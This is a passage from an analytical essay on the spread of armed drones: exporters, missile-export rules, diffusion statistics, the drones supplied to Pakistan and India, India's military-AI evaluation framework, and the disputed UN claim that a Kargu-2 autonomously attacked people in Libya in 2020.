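Their view of which states could build drones did not hold up for Turkey. In May 2016 they wrote that Turkey had been unable to produce its own version of the Predator, an American drone from the 1990s, and was trying to buy the Reaper. The Turkish army had received its first six Turkish-made TB2 drones that March, and by September it was using them against the Kurdish armed group PKK. The TB2 is smaller than the Predator, so their claim was narrowly defensible. But by 2021 Turkey had overtaken China as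 the world's largest supplier of military drones, according to CNAS.

Elsewhere the industrial argument held up. India gave up on its own armed drone in January 2024 after more than a decade of work, and Indonesia cancelled the Black Eagle in 2022 after at least seven years. But such failures mattered less than the brothers expected, because a state that cannot build a drone can import one. Indonesia already had six Chinese drones when it cancelled its own project, and it has since ordered Turkish ones.

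Any count of states that own armed drones overstates the number that can fight with them. Drone Wars UK cites a 2019 US military report suggesting that crashes and maintenance problems had left Iraq with a single working Chinese CH-4. Jordan was reportedly so unhappy with its six CH-4s that it tried to sell them. Turkmenistan has displayed TB2s at parades, but it is unclear whether it can operate them. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) lists 26 owners, four of which had drones that might not work.

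Crews and doctrine take years to develop, but a seller can shorten the wait by sending people along with the aircraft. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and was using them in a war that autumn, so soon that Turkish contractors may have flown them. Contractors probably also fly the Chinese and Turkish drones at an eastern Libyan airbase.

The Gilli brothers' strongest argument was that drones are vulnerable to air defences. Ukraine's TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first months of the 2022 invasion, but their strikes declined over the summer, and Ukraine lost at least eight of them. American officials and Ukrainian pilots later argued against sending Reapers because Russia would shoot them down. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), which the brothers wrote with three co-authors, restates their case and argues that air warfare remains a contest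 between hiding and finding. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, who were on the other side of the debate about proliferation, had predicted in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016) that drones would rarely win wars between states, but that governments would keep using them against terrorists and domestic opponents. The best counterexample is Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020, though Armenia was defending itself with Soviet-era equipment.

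The prediction about domestic opponents has held up well. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* counted 15 states that had carried out strikes inside their own borders and 12 that had struck other countries, the first time domestic use had been more common. Domestic use creates a need for assurance that the argument about military power leaves out. In December 2023 a Nigerian drone strike killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival. Nigeria's drones have not changed the balance of power between states, but its air force would have benefited from better training and stricter rules on when to fire.

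### Threat, skill, status and sellers

Two statistical studies examined which states sought or acquired drones. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, assembled the first systematic data set on the spread of drones, armed and unarmed, and used it to compare two explanations for that spread, states' desire for drones and their ability to get them.

States facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and technical capacity strongly predicted which states would obtain the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggested that each had its own incentives. Elected leaders have reason to keep pilots out of danger, while a dictator who distrusts his officers might like a weapon that a small, loyal crew can operate.

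The threat finding makes sense if drones work against insurgents, and there is some evidence that they do. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022) compared terrorism in each owner state before and after it acquired armed drones. A newspaper summary, *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?* (Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), put the drop at about six attacks and 31 deaths a year. The researchers were more confident that terrorism fell than they were about the size of the drop, which varied with their modelling choices. A government that buys drones may also be stepping up its campaign in other ways, and it would be hard to separate those effects from the effect of the drones.

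*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) covered a longer period than the first study, using yearly data from 1994 to 2019, and distinguished pursuing armed drones from obtaining them. Security threats mattered again, and states that sought status were more likely to pursue armed drones. The type of government made no significant difference from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies to pursue and obtain armed drones.

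The researchers attribute the change to a supply shock, a sudden shift in who will sell a weapon and on what terms. China had entered the export market, which made buying much easier for non-democracies but only a little easier for democracies. Timing matters to this argument because, if autocrats had just wanted armed drones more than elected leaders did, the difference should have appeared before 2011 too.

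That inference is weaker than it looks, because only three states, the United States, Britain and Israel, had armed drones before 2011. Three cases, all democracies, are too few to show much about who obtains armed drones. The data on which states pursued them should be more informative. Demand might also have changed around 2011, when uprisings and civil wars gave several Arab governments new reasons to want armed drones.

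The sales records in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* are more convincing. The same three scholars wrote the article for *Foreign Affairs* in late 2020, and it is available from Majalla. Of the 18 states that obtained armed drones from 2011 to 2019, 11 bought them from China, and nine of those 11 were not democracies. The United States exported armed drones to one new owner, France. Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

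The shock also changed the conditions attached to a sale. American policy from 2015 required buyers to follow international humanitarian law and not to use drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy its armed Reapers. China imposed fewer restrictions, which a retired Chinese general described as a selling point. Buyers who disliked the American conditions could now buy from China instead.

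The seven middle powers show how poorly any single cause predicts the outcome. The dates and routes below come from Drone Wars UK.

| State | Armed drones by November 2026 | How it got them |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Yes, since about 2014 | Its own designs |
| Pakistan | Yes, since 2015 | A drone probably derived from a Chinese design, then Chinese and Turkish imports |
| Turkey | Yes, since 2016 | Its own designs |
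| Ukraine | Yes, since 2019 | Imports from Turkey |
| India | No | Its own project failed; deliveries from an American order are due in 2029 |
| South Korea | No | A Korean company plans to build an American design jointly with its maker |
| Singapore | Not listed | None |

South Korea and Singapore are the richest states in the table and among the most technically able, but neither is listed as owning armed drones. Iran acquired them while under sanctions. South Korea faces a severe threat, but a slow drone would probably not last long against North Korean air defences, so it offers less advantage there than it does to a government fighting insurgents. India had the threat, the engineers and the ambition, but spent more than a decade trying and failing to build the kind of armed drone that Turkey was selling.

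### The missile rules that kept American drones at home

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) was one reason the United States did not sell armed drones to many more countries in the 2010s. The United States and six other countries founded this informal arrangement in 1987 to limit the spread of systems that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It now has 35 members, including Turkey, and each applies shared guidelines through its own laws.

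According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), Category I of the regime covers drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members should presume strongly against exporting them. Category II includes drones that fly as far with a smaller load, and members have more freedom to sell those. Treating drones as missiles made some sense in 1987, when most of them flew short surveillance trips or one-way missions to test missile accuracy, but it made less sense for the Reaper, which returns from its missions and can be reused.

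China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. It has claimed that its export models fall just below Category I, but press and expert reports have named it as an exporter of Category I drones. The TB2 carries well under 500 kilograms, so Turkey could sell it without overcoming the presumption of denial. The rules therefore restricted the United States more than its competitors, because it made the largest drones and took the guidelines seriously.

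From 2017 the United States asked the other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime to relax the rules for slower drones, but they did not agree. On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration acted alone, announcing that it would treat certain Category I drones that cannot exceed 800 kilometres an hour as less restricted Category II systems. President Biden kept this policy, and in January 2025 his outgoing administration gave officials more flexibility to judge exports case by case (Wilson and Swope 2025, *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*). On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter jets.

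The United States had an openly commercial purpose in reinterpreting the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) rules. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an American official who wanted the country to become "the premier drone provider" and stop leaving the market to Turkish and Chinese makers. The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy the more than 100 MQ-9s it had requested.

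Supporters of looser rules argue that refusing to sell drones did not stop their spread and only sent buyers to China. The record from 2011 to 2019 supports them. But Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could help justify looser rules for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Drone Wars UK called the 2020 decision a breach of the agreement.

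Looser rules have not yet brought the United States many new customers. It notified Congress of sales to Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates in 2020, but the Biden administration paused the Emirati sale, and the drones that reached Taiwan in 2026 appear to be unarmed. Canada and Denmark expect their first SkyGuardians in 2028. Most drones ordered after the 2025 change will arrive even later, so price, politics and slow production probably now limit American exports more than the MTCR does.

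Under the guidelines, governments must weigh the risk of spreading weapons of mass destruction, the buyer's missile programmes and the danger of terrorists getting hold of the technology. They also seek promises about end use and resale. But they don't have to check whether the buyer can use a drone lawfully, including whether its crews can tell a wedding from a meeting of insurgents. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that no binding instrument deals specifically with armed drones.

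### Turkey's turn

Turkey gained the most from the gap the United States had left in the market. CNAS recorded 633 transfers of military drones, including unarmed drones and loitering munitions, between 1995 and 1 September 2023. It counted sales, leases, gifts and cases where an owner passed drones on. About 40% of the transfers went to the European theatre and 134 to the Middle East. Africa received 84, 51 of them after the start of 2020. Chinese sales peaked in 2014. In 2022 six countries acquired military drones for the first time, and all six bought armed Turkish TB2s.

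For armed drones alone, the dataset lists 69 sales to 40 countries since 2018 by the three main sellers. Turkey made 65% of them (about 45), China 26% (about 18) and the United States 8% (about six). These percentages exclude other exporters such as Israel and Iran, so Turkey's share of the whole market was smaller. There were also fewer new owners than sales, since several countries bought more than once.

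According to Drone Wars UK, 24 countries obtained their first armed drones from Turkey between the start of 2021 and November 2026. CNAS attributes Turkey's sales to good publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and to fast delivery. The publicity fits what Rogers called observability. Horowitz's theory explains the appeal of a low price and a seller who trains the crews.

Turkey's customers include Poland, Romania, Croatia, Albania and Kosovo, along with military governments in the Sahel. If the supply explanation for the gap between democracies and non-democracies is right, the gap should have narrowed after 2020, because Turkey was willing to sell to democracies. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann also expected it to narrow, but mainly because of American exports. Their data end in 2019, so testing this would require extending the series.

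### Why a smooth curve misleads

Three states had armed drones before 2011, and 18 more acquired them by the end of 2019, a sevenfold increase to 21 in nine years. The number of owners grew by an average of about 24% a year (7^(1/9) − 1), which is equivalent to doubling every 3.2 years.

The count of 21 is not settled. Schwartz and colleagues counted 18 owners in total, and Schwartz and Fuhrmann wrote in August 2022 that those 18 were all the countries that had fielded armed drones to date. Both had also worked on the count of 21, and their third collaborator on it co-authored the study that counted 18. They may have changed their definition or dropped doubtful cases. If 18 is the right total, the number of owners grew by about 22% a year, doubling every 3.5 years.

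Either way, steady growth fits the years in between quite well. Growth of 24% a year would give about nine owners at the end of 2015 and ten by the autumn of 2016. Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* counted at least ten in February 2016, and Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann wrote of almost a dozen later that year.

Of the 18 new owners, 11 bought from a single country that had recently started to export. Without them there would have been ten owners in 2019, and growth of about 14% a year. That estimate is probably too low, as some of the 11 would have found another seller. The actual growth fits the early part of a Bass curve, when few states have adopted and p is tiny, so the total grows at a rate of about q. This would put q, the imitation coefficient, at about 0.22. Imitation may have played a part, but the fit of the curve is no evidence that it did, because the new exporter could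 also have raised the growth rate.

In a hypothetical case, three states have armed drones and 20 others want them, but no one will sell to the 20, so the count stays at three for years. Then a new seller appears, and each year a fifth of the states still waiting complete a purchase. The count rises to about 7, then 10, 13, 15 and 16. An analyst who fits steady growth to those five years gets roughly 40% a year and predicts nearly 90 owners after five more. The true number would be 21, because only 23 states ever wanted the weapon. Sales are highest in the seller's first year, whereas an S-curve driven by imitation starts slowly.

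Forecasts made in 2019 would also have been too high, though by less. Growth of 24% a year from 21 owners gives about 93 by November 2026, and growth of 22% from 18 owners gives about 71. Drone Wars UK lists 54. The comparison is rough because its definitions differ from the scholars', but its own count grew by about 18% a year, from 26 in May 2022 to 54 in November 2026.

Some of that slowdown may be the flattening of an S-curve as the states that most want armed drones get them. Yet the number would have been much lower without Turkey, and the curve up to 2019 gave no sign of Turkey's rise as a seller. Ukraine was the only other state among the seven middle powers to have received TB2s by then. The useful evidence in 2019 was what Turkey charged, how soon it could deliver and which governments it would refuse. The same three factors are a good starting point for predicting who will get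 autonomous targeting next.

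## Pakistan and India: what sellers supply along with the drones

Military drone sales usually include more than the aircraft, such as crew training, jamming equipment, a local factory or limits on where the buyer may fly. Pakistan has bought armed drones from China and Turkey, and India has bought expendable ones from Israel. The two countries used drones against each other in May 2025. Neither seems to have received much assurance from its sellers, although India has written down how it wants to evaluate military AI.

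### What sellers add to the deal

The political scientists Michael Boyle and Wojtek Wolfe have collected the fullest data on these extras. *Diplomatic Drones?* (2026), their article as summarised in the Indian foreign-policy magazine India's World, argues that states use drone sales to draw buyers into closer and more dependent relationships.

Boyle and Wolfe began with SIPRI's arms-transfer database, which lists 294 transfers of military drones, armed and unarmed, from 2001 to 2023. Five sellers accounted for 275 of them. For each of those, they recorded, as a yes or no, whether the seller also supplied radars, crewed aircraft, counter-drone systems or electronic-warfare equipment, which jams or deceives enemy radios and radars. They counted anything supplied at the same time as the drones or within three years. They recorded in the same way whether there were agreements to train the buyer's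 crews or to fly or produce the drones jointly.

They then sorted the sellers into three types, using a scheme that SIPRI had devised for arms sales to the Third World:

- A hegemonic exporter wants influence. It cuts prices to squeeze out rivals, bundles other equipment with the drones and ties the buyer in with long contracts. But a reckless customer could embarrass it or drag it into a war, so it also tries to impose conditions.
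- An industrial exporter wants money and a foothold in the buyer's market. It pays little attention to what the buyer does with the drones.
- A restrictive exporter sells to close allies, so it has less need of either lures or conditions.

Nobody outside a government can see why it approved a sale, so the labels describe only how sellers behave.

| Seller | Type | Transfers | Also supplied electronic-warfare equipment | Also agreed joint production or investment |
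|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Industrial | 101 | 30% | 36% |
| United States | Restrictive | 82 | 43% | 2% |
| Turkey | Hegemonic | 42 | 83% | 38% |
| China | Hegemonic | 39 | 51% | 15% |
| Iran | Hegemonic to a lesser extent | 11 | 36% | 36% |

Training agreements followed 23.8% of Turkish transfers (ten agreements), 2.4% of American ones (two) and 1.9% of Israeli ones (two). A later sentence in the article contradicts these figures, saying that Israel and China concluded no training agreements and that Turkey's rate was 7.1%. "Training" in that sentence is almost certainly a slip for "joint operation", because the passage is about joint operation and 7.1% of Turkey's 42 transfers is three, not ten. The literal reading would also conflict with the article's account of China, which trains foreign drone pilots in China and sends trainers abroad.

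The article's joint-production figures are consistent with one another, implying 64 agreements, of which Israel made 36, or 56.25%. But the article wrongly describes Israel as more likely than most sellers to supply electronic-warfare equipment. Its rate is the lowest of the five.

Some of the statistical tests are weak. Boyle and Wolfe ran 35 models that allowed for the buyer's military spending and type of government, and eight gave significant results. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two. They also checked whether a defence agreement already existed, to try to rule out that friendly states simply buy drones from each other. Their data on agreements stop in 2010, and they used the 2010 data for every later sale. Turkey has sold most of its drones since then, so the check would miss, for example, a 2015 agreement that led to a Turkish drone sale.

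The training figures are probably too low. Boyle and Wolfe found the agreements by searching news and journal databases, which would catch an announced training deal but could miss training included in a purchase contract. Some of the 98% of American customers with no recorded training agreement may therefore still have been trained. The ranking of sellers also depends on the source. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) cites CNAS data that put Turkey first and Israel fifth, while the SIPRI count has Israel first.

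This research covers only one of the five parts of assurance, operator training, and records only whether crews received it, not what they learned. A course on take-off and landing counts the same as one on the conditions in which targeting software fails. The data contain no trial results, operating limits, legal reviews or rules on who may approve an attack. They also exclude loitering munitions, because reliable sales figures don't exist. This is a serious gap, since loitering munitions are more likely than large reusable drones to search for their own targets.

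### Pakistan's two suppliers

Boyle and Wolfe compared China's and Turkey's dealings with Pakistan in detail. Because the buyer is the same, differences between the two relationships should come mostly from the sellers.

By one count, China sold Pakistan 113 drones between 2011 and 2019: 53 Wing Loongs, 50 CH-3s and ten CH-4As. The largest deal, for 48 Wing Loongs in 2018, came with steep discounts. Chinese makers generally charge 50 to 75% less than American makers for broadly similar aircraft. China also supplied radars, electronic-warfare equipment and counter-drone systems, and agreed to produce drones jointly with Pakistani companies. Working with China also helped Pakistan develop the Burraq, an armed drone that Pakistan has used for targeted killings.

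Pakistan bought its CH-4s at a low price, but they carry a Chinese missile, the AR-1, so Pakistan had to keep ordering AR-1s from China even though many of them failed. A buyer with independent test results might have learned how reliable the missile was before committing to the drone. It isn't clear what Pakistan knew about this when it signed.

Pakistan was dissatisfied with its Chinese drones, so it bought TB2s from Turkey in 2021 and the larger Akinci in 2022. Within three years of each sale, Turkey had also supplied electronic-warfare equipment, counter-drone systems and training. The two countries agreed to develop a long-endurance drone together, and Turkey has helped a Pakistani technology park near Rawalpindi build warheads for the Turkish drones.

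Turkish drones also make buyers dependent on the seller. Boyle and Wolfe, citing the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works to prevent wars, report that only Turkish companies make the small guided rockets that fit some of the drones, and that customers depend on Turkey to maintain the optics and upgrade the AI software that makes the weapons more precise. Crews who have learned one maker's controls are also reluctant to switch to another's.

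The software upgrades matter most for assurance, because test results for one version may not hold for the next. Pakistan can judge whether an upgrade needs new tests or a new legal review only if Turkey tells it what has changed, and neither government has published evidence that this happens.

Turkey does attach conditions. Mustafa Murat Şeker, a senior official at the state agency that runs Turkey's defence industry, said in July 2024 that Turkish exports came with end-use agreements. The drones carry GPS trackers, which would reveal whether a buyer had moved them out of the approved area or resold them, and sensitive products have extra software for tracking and control. İsmail Demir, who ran the agency, said that Turkey could switch off exported drones if someone used them against Turkey or in a conflict that went against its interests. Similar claims that China can use its satellites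 to limit what buyers do remain unproven.

These measures protect Turkey. A tracker shows where a drone flew but not whether its crew attacked the right people. Under the Geneva draft, the people using a weapon should be able to deactivate it in time. A switch in Ankara would not help a Pakistani officer who realises during an attack that he has the wrong house. Crisis Group has urged Turkey to strengthen its export practices, partly to reduce the danger to civilians.

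Operator training is the part of assurance that Pakistan is known to have received. Pakistan would have to do any legal review itself. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, which requires weapons reviews, but *Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2017), a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, treats them as required of every state under customary law. Some governments dispute that.

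### Israeli weapons and an Indian framework

India's main foreign partner in loitering munitions is Israel. India reportedly owns the radar-homing Harpy and has also acquired the Harop, a later design with a camera and a radio link that let an operator choose the target. In 2021 the Indian army ordered the SkyStriker, which the Israeli company Elbit makes in Bengaluru with an Indian firm, Alpha Design. According to Boyle and Wolfe, Israeli companies usually work this way, forming partnerships abroad and sometimes letting the local firm put its own name on a drone that uses Israeli technology.

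Joint production gives the buyer jobs, spare parts and engineers who know how to assemble the weapon, but it may not include the data used to train and test the software. A factory can install a targeting program on a thousand drones without anyone there knowing which images it was trained on or how often it mistook a bus for a troop carrier. An Indian ministry that wanted to check the software would have to negotiate for the maker's test results or run its own trials.

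India does have a document that describes such checks, the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. General Anil Chauhan, the head of the armed forces, and Samir Kamat, the chairman of DRDO, India's defence research organisation, launched it on 17 October 2024. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) lists its five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework sets criteria for judging AI against these principles, and a companion set of guidelines describes measures developers can build in to meet them. At the launch, Chauhan stressed that military AI had to withstand attacks by an adversary, according to DRDO (2024).

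The principles translate roughly as follows for a loitering munition that recognises vehicles. Reliability concerns error rates on the test range, and robustness concerns whether those rates hold up in dust, under camouflage or against an enemy who has studied the software. Safety and security would include preventing intruders from tampering with the program. Transparency should mean that an evaluator can see what data the developers used and how the software reaches its answers. Fairness and privacy apply more to software that handles information about people, but they would matter a great deal if a weapon picked out individuals.

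The framework could therefore produce test evidence and perhaps a stated range of safe operating conditions, but its five principles don't include a legal review or a rule about who may launch a search for targets. India addresses human control separately, in its diplomacy. The Permanent Mission of India's *Statement by India, High-Level Segment of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026) describes human judgement and oversight as essential to reducing risks and complying with the law.

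The framework, like Britain's JSP 936, might not cover older weapons such as the Harpy, which may contain no AI. The guidelines apply while engineers prepare data, train the software and test it, and a foreign weapon has already been through those stages before an Indian evaluator sees it.

No weapon is publicly known to have passed or failed an ETAI evaluation. Armed forces keep such results secret, so a few evaluations may have taken place, but the public evidence suggests that the system is at an early stage. The defence ministry presented ETAI as a structured approach for developers and evaluators, whereas Directive 3000.09 requires named officials to approve certain weapons before troops receive them. In February 2026 India's diplomats described the principles as a foundation for further discussion on regulating military AI. India has a Defence AI Council to set strategy and a Defence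 AI Project Agency to carry it out, but Gowri (2026), writing for an Indian air power research centre that July, still saw a need for comprehensive regulatory mechanisms.

It would also help to know who does the evaluating. DRDO designs weapons, and its chairman helped launch the framework. If DRDO's laboratories evaluate its own products, the check will be less independent than one by an outside office with the power to reject them.

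### What both sides fired in May 2025

India attacked sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir on 7 May 2025, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir in April. The fighting lasted four days. India's government said afterwards that its loitering munitions had destroyed radars and missile systems. Pakistan's military said on 8 May that it had shot down 25 Israeli-made Harops. India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones across the border in one night. It said early examination of the wreckage pointed to Turkish-made Songars, small armed drones that an operator flies by remote control.

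India's use of loitering munitions is well established, since India announced it and Pakistan displayed wreckage. The numbers are much less certain, because each side had good reason to exaggerate how many enemy drones it shot down and how many of its own got through.

There is no good public evidence that any weapon selected its own target. India's claim to have hit radars doesn't show that one did, since an operator can guide a Harop onto a radar by hand. Six months after the fighting, the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, wrote in *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) that drones with autonomous functions were already in use around the world but that the degree of their autonomy was unclear.

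Turkey's export controls had no visible effect either. Boyle and Wolfe write that Turkey had reason to worry about Pakistan using Turkish drones against India in Kashmir, and Demir had described a switch for conflicts that went against Turkish interests. But Turkey sided with Pakistan in May 2025. If India identified the wreckage correctly, Turkey had no wish to stop the flights, so we can't tell from this episode whether it could have.

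### A ban and the weapons it would cover

Pakistan has campaigned against autonomous weapons for about a decade. The Permanent Mission of Pakistan's *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, from the run-up to a 2016 treaty conference, described such weapons as "illegal, unethical, inhumane and unaccountable". It called for a pre-emptive ban and an immediate halt to production by any state already developing them. The mission's later *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* proposed a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the UN Security Council that military AI without human control could destabilise the world, according to Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military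 AI* (2025).

India opposes a ban on autonomous weapons but is open to some rules. In an undated statement to the Geneva experts, the Permanent Mission of India said that it favoured binding arms control treaties in principle, but that much more work was needed before negotiating one on autonomous weapons. It could accept a political agreement in the meantime. *India and the Global LAWS Debates* (Pradhan, 2025) describes the policy as support for flexible, voluntary commitments. India's reasons are partly humanitarian. *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a Government of India working paper for the Geneva talks, suggests that new technology could improve compliance with the laws of war.

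The Permanent Mission of India's *Statements during GGE LAWS March 2025* (2025) proposed defining an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target with lethal effect" without human intervention. The experts' December draft used the same three verbs. The phrase "with lethal effect" could have excluded weapons built to destroy equipment, such as the anti-radar Harpy, although an attack on a radar can easily kill its crew. In September 2025 India questioned the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement", noting in the Permanent Mission's *Statement by India on Chair's Text* (2025) that the experts had already agreed in 2019 on the simpler term "human judgement".

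| | Pakistan | India |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A ban, through a new protocol | Too early to negotiate a treaty; a political agreement is possible |
| Main foreign drone sellers | China and Turkey | Israel, with American armed drones on order |
| Weapons | Remotely piloted armed drones, some made in Pakistan | Loitering munitions, reportedly including the radar-homing Harpy |
| Public framework for evaluating military AI | None known | ETAI, since 2024 |

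Each country's position suits the weapons it owns. Most of Pakistan's known drones have a pilot on the ground, so a ban on autonomous weapons would restrict it little today. The ban would do more to restrict India, a richer rival that reportedly already has one. This doesn't prove that either government is insincere, and Pakistan's arguments about accountability would be just as good if it owned autonomous weapons too.

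Pakistan may find it harder to keep calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. *Where One-Way Attack & Loitering Munition Designs Are Converging*, published by Quwa, which covers Pakistan's defence industry, describes how expendable drones have made long-range precision attacks possible without expensive launch aircraft. Quwa illustrates the article with the Mudamir-LR, made by the Pakistani company Sysverve. The ban Pakistan wants would not cover a drone that flies to a fixed location, but it would cover one that flies to an area and then looks for a radar there. Engineers could make that change mostly in software.

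Neither government has to resolve this soon. The November 2026 review conference ended with only a pledge of further talks aimed at developing rules within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A state's vote is also a poor guide to how it checks its weapons, since Pakistan wants the stricter law but has published no method for checking its own, while India has published a method and argues for looser law.

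### Can a seller's conditions hold when there is another seller?

The United States tried in 2016 to get exporters to accept common standards, so that buyers couldn't simply shop around for the easiest terms. It had set strict export rules for its own military drones the year before. The resulting joint declaration on armed drones, which UNIDIR reprints in full, has five principles:

1. International law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law, applies to armed drones as it does to other weapons.
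2. States should export them responsibly and in line with existing arms control norms.
3. Exporters should consider whether the buyer has kept its international obligations.
4. States should be open about exports, voluntarily and with due regard for national security.
5. Governments should keep discussing how to transfer and use armed drones responsibly.

None of them requires training, test data or a rule on who may approve an attack. *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (Jensen, 2016) reported that Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thought the declaration's standards were too low. An article on Lawfare, a website about national security law, predicted that the declaration would do little to slow the spread of armed drones and might hurt American exports.

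The declaration began with 44 states and had 53 by August 2017. Singapore, South Korea and Ukraine signed, while India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey did not. Of the five main sellers, only the United States signed. The other four made 193 of the 275 transfers (70%) in Boyle and Wolfe's data. Some signatories were China's customers, including Nigeria, whose army still killed people in a drone strike on a religious festival in 2023.

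UNIDIR reported that some governments thought the declaration paid too much attention to exports and too little to how states used drones, especially in other countries. Others saw it as a deal a few like-minded states had made among themselves. India prefers to rely on its own controls. It abstained on a UN resolution about the Arms Trade Treaty in November 2025, saying its export system already met the treaty's aims (Permanent Mission of India, *India's Explanation of Vote*, 2025).

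Without common standards, a seller's power over its customer depends on how much the customer would have to pay to switch suppliers. Suppose one seller offers a fleet for $100 million and a rival offers a similar one for $110 million. Before it signs, the buyer will accept the cheaper seller's conditions only if complying costs less than $10 million. Ten years later, it has trained its crews and stocked missiles that fit nothing else. If the seller cuts off support, the buyer must spend $110 million on the rival's fleet and perhaps $20 million on retraining. In principle, the seller can now enforce a condition that costs the buyer up to $130 million.

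A second seller weakens a seller's conditions most at the time of purchase, before the buyer has committed itself. But a buyer that already flies both sellers' drones is in a stronger position, because losing one seller's support grounds only part of its force. Pakistan is such a buyer, though Boyle and Wolfe found relatively few countries that bought from two of the main sellers at the same time.

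The seller must also want to enforce its conditions. If Turkey disabled a customer's drones in the middle of a war, every other customer would notice and could buy from China instead. A Turkish government would probably do it to protect its own troops, but it seems much less likely to do it because a customer's crews had been careless about civilians. Baykar, which makes the TB2, has been firmer about refusing sales. Its chief executive, Haluk Bayraktar, has said that it won't sell to India, because it sells only to friendly nations and doesn't want to profit from both sides of a conflict.

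That refusal, along with India's rivalry with China, leaves India with the United States, Israel and its own factories. Pakistan can't buy from Israel, with which it has no diplomatic relations, and has found no American seller. Each country therefore has fewer suppliers to choose from than the size of the market suggests. India ordered American drones even though they will probably come with stricter conditions than Israeli ones usually do, which suggests that a buyer will accept terms it could avoid elsewhere if it wants a particular weapon badly enough.

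Competition could also help buyers obtain trial results. A country with two eager sellers can ask for them along with a discount, and they would cost the seller far less than a factory. Pakistan got lower prices, warhead production and a joint development project from its two suppliers. Neither Pakistan nor the suppliers have said that it also asked how often their weapons hit the wrong target.

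## Libya in 2020: the Turkish Kargu-2 and the question of human control

Turkey openly sells drones to Pakistan, along with training and joint development, but in Libya it defied a UN embargo to arm one side of a civil war. That war produced the best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people. In April 2019 Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised government. The United Arab Emirates and Russia supplied Haftar, while Turkey backed the government. The Turkish weapons included the Kargu-2, a four-rotor loitering munition made by STM, a Turkish state-owned company. It weighs about 7 kilograms and can fly for half an hour.

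### Two sentences in a 548-page report

The claim rests on paragraph 63 of the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), by the panel that monitors the arms embargo for the UN Security Council. The paragraph describes an offensive that the Tripoli government announced on 27 March 2020, in which Turkish air defences kept Haftar's aircraft away while Turkish drones gathered intelligence. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed" to attack without a data connection to the operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

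The "or" leaves open whether piloted drones did the hunting. The second sentence describes how the weapons were set up, not any particular strike. A weapon with terminal guidance, for example, can attack without a data link but does not choose its own target. The word "find" does suggest that the Kargu-2 searched for targets itself, but the panel gave no example of one doing so.

The panel also gave no date, place or number of drones. Press accounts, including Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), put the attack in March 2020, but the panel dated only the start of the offensive. Haftar's forces lost the western coast in April and left the outskirts of Tripoli in early June, so the attacks could have happened at any time that spring. In a table of embargo violations, the panel recorded that it had identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 on 27 May and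 that Turkey was responsible.

It is also unclear who launched the drones. They were used in support of the Tripoli government, but Turkish advisers were helping run the campaign and Turks operated some of the intelligence equipment, so the crews could have been Libyan or Turkish.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, think-tank papers, social media and its own analysis. It travelled to Libya in late November 2020, months after the battle. It did not need to find out which mode the crews had used, because sending any weapon to Libya broke the embargo. The same table lists a Harpy, which can much more plausibly be called autonomous, and the panel named no state as its supplier.

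### How the casualties got into the story

One headline in May 2021 read "The Age of Autonomous Killer Robots May Already Be Here". Some outlets were more careful. A story carried by the American public broadcaster KPBS (2021) noted that the panel had not explicitly said the weapons killed anyone.

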